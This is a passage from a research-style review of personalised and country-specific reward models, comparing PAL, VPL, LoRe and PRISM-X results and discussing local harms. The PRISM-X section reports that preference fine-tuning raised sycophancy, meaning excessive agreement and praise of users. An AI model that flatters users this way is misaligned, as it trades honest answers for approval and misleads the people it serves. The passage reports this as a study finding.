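- *PAL* (2024) represents each person as a mixture of shared prototypes. The mixture defines an ideal point, and answers closer to it score higher.
- Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses an encoder to turn someone's past comparisons into a list of numbers that the reward model takes as an extra input.
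- Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use the weighted sum above. They fix the shared functions after training and fit only the weights for each new person.
- Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, learn starting weights that adapt well after a single training step, and they give more influence during training to people whose choices are hard to predict.
- Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, represent a person as a probability distribution, which is wider when there is little evidence about them.

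The last method predicts the probability of a choice as $\sigma\big(\mu/\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}\big)$, where $\mu$ is the weighted average of the reward gaps from the shared functions and $s^2$ is their weighted variance. If $\mu$ is 1 and the functions all give the same gap, the prediction is 73%. If the gaps differ enough that $s^2$ is 4, it falls to 65%.

Two research groups tested several of these methods on new PRISM users, with very different results:

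| Method | Accuracy according to Bose and colleagues | Accuracy according to Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward model | 61.0% | 64.2% |
| VPL | 58.2% | 64.0% |
| PAL | 59.0% | 61.4% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.1% |
| Cai and colleagues' method | not tested | 65.2% |

Bose and colleagues found that LoRe was 10 points better than a single shared model, whereas Cai and colleagues found it was 1 point worse. Both groups used PRISM participants with at least six conversations and split them into equal halves. Cai and colleagues were promoting their own method, but their results for the older methods are easier to believe, because LoRe's 71% would require accurate weights from an average of fewer than four training examples per new user.

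Cai and colleagues also report that a version of their method was only 38% accurate for the tenth of participants with the lowest accuracy. This could happen even if the method worked equally well for everyone. If the model were 65% accurate for each participant and each had about ten test pairs, chance alone would put the average for the lowest tenth at around 38%.

Scarce data limit every method. *EXACT* (2026) trained a separate small add-on to the reward model for each of 10 PRISM users, who had about 20 comparisons each. Accuracy was between 50% and 59%, depending on the underlying model. Training a separate model for a small country is a similar approach, applied to a group instead of one person.

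Demographic details don't make up for a lack of recorded choices. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, gave such details to language models predicting people's choices in PRISM. Accuracy rose from 51.7% to 55.0% for a model with 3 billion parameters but fell from 54.4% to 53.9% for one with 70 billion. The researchers kept only pairs on which several automatic judges disagreed, so low scores were to be expected.

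The field relies heavily on PRISM. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy point out that it is the only public dataset in which identifiable users, surveyed about their preferences, give numerical ratings to several models' answers to the same prompt. Methods that need only comparisons between answers could also use the Community Alignment dataset.

### Asking the same people two years later

The best test of personalisation so far involved the people whose preferences the models had learned. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries about two years after the original study. Each participant talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which:

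- the original 8-billion-parameter model
- the same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM labels
- the same model after a personalised form of DPO, with a short learned code for each participant
- a Llama model whose prompt described the participant

All four models replied to the participant's opening message, and participants chose the personalised model's reply 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the original model's 22.0% and the prompted model's 17.7%. After full conversations, they rated the pooled model 4.3 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale, and the personalised model 5.8 points higher. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on a diverse group's labels, and adapting to the individual added only 1.5 points.

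For half the participants, the prompted model received only demographic details such as age, gender and employment. These participants gave it an average rating of 52, compared with 59 from those whose prompt also included a profile based on their earlier choices. The personalised model averaged 65. The prompted model scored lower partly because its replies were shorter. The results suggest that a description of someone's group is a poor substitute for their own choices. However, the experiment did not test a model adapted to each country, and its roughly ten participants per country would have been too few to do so.

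Fine-tuning that improved ratings also raised scores for sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise) by 0.5 on a 10-point scale, and for behaving like a friend rather than a tool by 0.6. Participants tended to reward both behaviours. A country's reward model could learn from short conversations to reward them too, and its developer might mistake this preference for part of the local culture.

When participants in the study saw what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although the share who used language models every day had risen from 5% to 32%. People may agree with an old statement even if they would no longer make the same choices, and 47% edited theirs when they had the option. Even so, general preferences seem to change slowly enough for old labels to remain useful.

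### Global and local harms

Some answers are harmful everywhere, such as instructions for poisoning a reservoir. Others, such as those that use a nickname for an ethnic group that outsiders take for an ordinary word, are harmful only in particular places. According to Oh and colleagues, *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), by Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, balances performance in many languages against reducing both global and local harms. Later benchmarks such as XL-SafetyBench rate how sensitive material is in individual countries.

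Giving less weight to labels that strongly disagree with the global model works badly for local harms. Suppose a reply contains a local slur that the global model doesn't detect, and the model scores the reply 3 points higher than a polite alternative. Local annotators recognise the slur and reject the reply, but the model's mistake reduces the weight of each of their labels to 0.05, so it takes 20 of them to equal one ordinary label.

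A local majority may also prefer a harmful answer. Oh and colleagues regard their weighting as a safeguard against this, but the formula depends only on the global model's scores, not on what the answers contain. It can reduce the influence of a preference for hateful replies, but also that of a preference for frank discussion of politics. If the global model also scores a hateful answer higher than the alternative, labels favouring that answer keep their full weight if they pass the filter.

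Harm and preference are sometimes hard to tell apart. For example, native speakers checking M-RewardBench preferred some harmful answers to refusals. In some such cases the local annotators may be careless about real danger, and in others the original standard may be too cautious.

A developer can handle safety separately by writing rules for which answers are unacceptable, removing the preference pairs that those rules decide, and training the local reward model on the rest. Local experts can then test the policy for harms that outsiders would miss. A foreign company's judgement about the rules may be as questionable as a local majority's. But if the developer relies on the labels alone and most annotators in a country enjoy jokes about a minority, users from that minority will always be outvoted.

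### For and against alignment by country

The case for country-specific models is strongest when the right answer depends on where someone is. Advice about tenancy law or about when to open a present should differ between Germany and Japan, whatever the user's personality. Yuan and colleagues handled such customs with one reward model for 19 cultures, which takes the culture as an input, so all the cultures share training data. Three policies trained with it gained 0.24 to 0.73 points on the 5-point NormCompass scale. Their CultureForest scores stayed the same or rose, unlike those of the policies trained with a general reward model. However, Yuan and colleagues trained the reward model on 1,636 documented norms and on answers scored by GPT, so it learned what reference collections describe as customary rather than what people in each country prefer.

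The small number of labels in most countries is a reason for caution, but a developer doesn't have to choose between a fully separate model and a fully shared one. For one type of comparison, a better estimate of a country's preference combines the two:

$$\hat p_c = \frac{n}{n+k}\,\bar p_c + \frac{k}{n+k}\,\bar p, \qquad k = \frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{s^2}$$

Here $\bar p_c$ is the share in the country's $n$ labels, $\bar p$ is the pooled share, and $s$ is the standard deviation of true preferences between countries. If the pooled share is near 50% and countries typically differ from it by 15 points, $k$ is about 11, so a dozen labels from a country get more weight than the pooled share. If countries differ by 2 points, $k$ is 625, and it takes more than 625 labels to do the same. A separate model is therefore hardest to justify for everyday requests, where Zhang, Milli and colleagues found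 little difference between countries.

Even with plenty of labels, a national model may serve minorities worse than a shared one. In the two-region example, 10% of people in region A prefer answer 2. When region A supplies 40% of the labels, the shared policy gives answer 2 69% of the time. A fully trained policy for region A alone would almost never give it, because it would follow the region's 90% majority. That would be better for most people in region A, but the minority would no longer benefit from the labels of people elsewhere who share their preference.

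Migrants fit badly into any system that assigns preferences by country. A Chilean in Toronto may want Canadian customs explained when she asks about her workplace and a Chilean point of view when she asks about her parents, so either country could be the wrong choice. A model that infers her location from her internet address will not detect which perspective she wants, and one that infers her culture from her name may stereotype her. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that treating countries as uniform can hide internal minorities and reinforce such stereotypes, and that the same technique could help people produce propaganda for particular regions.

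Users also seem to find being classified less acceptable than being asked what they prefer. In PRISM-X, participants gave an average acceptability score of 74 out of 100 to methods that ask for their preferences or ratings, and 52 to methods that infer preferences from information such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits.

A developer could use country only as a starting point. Cai and colleagues start every new user from the same weights, but a developer with enough local labels could instead start from the average weights for the user's country and adjust them as the user rates answers. The Chilean in Toronto would then start with a guess about her preferences, which she could soon correct by rating answers or changing a setting.
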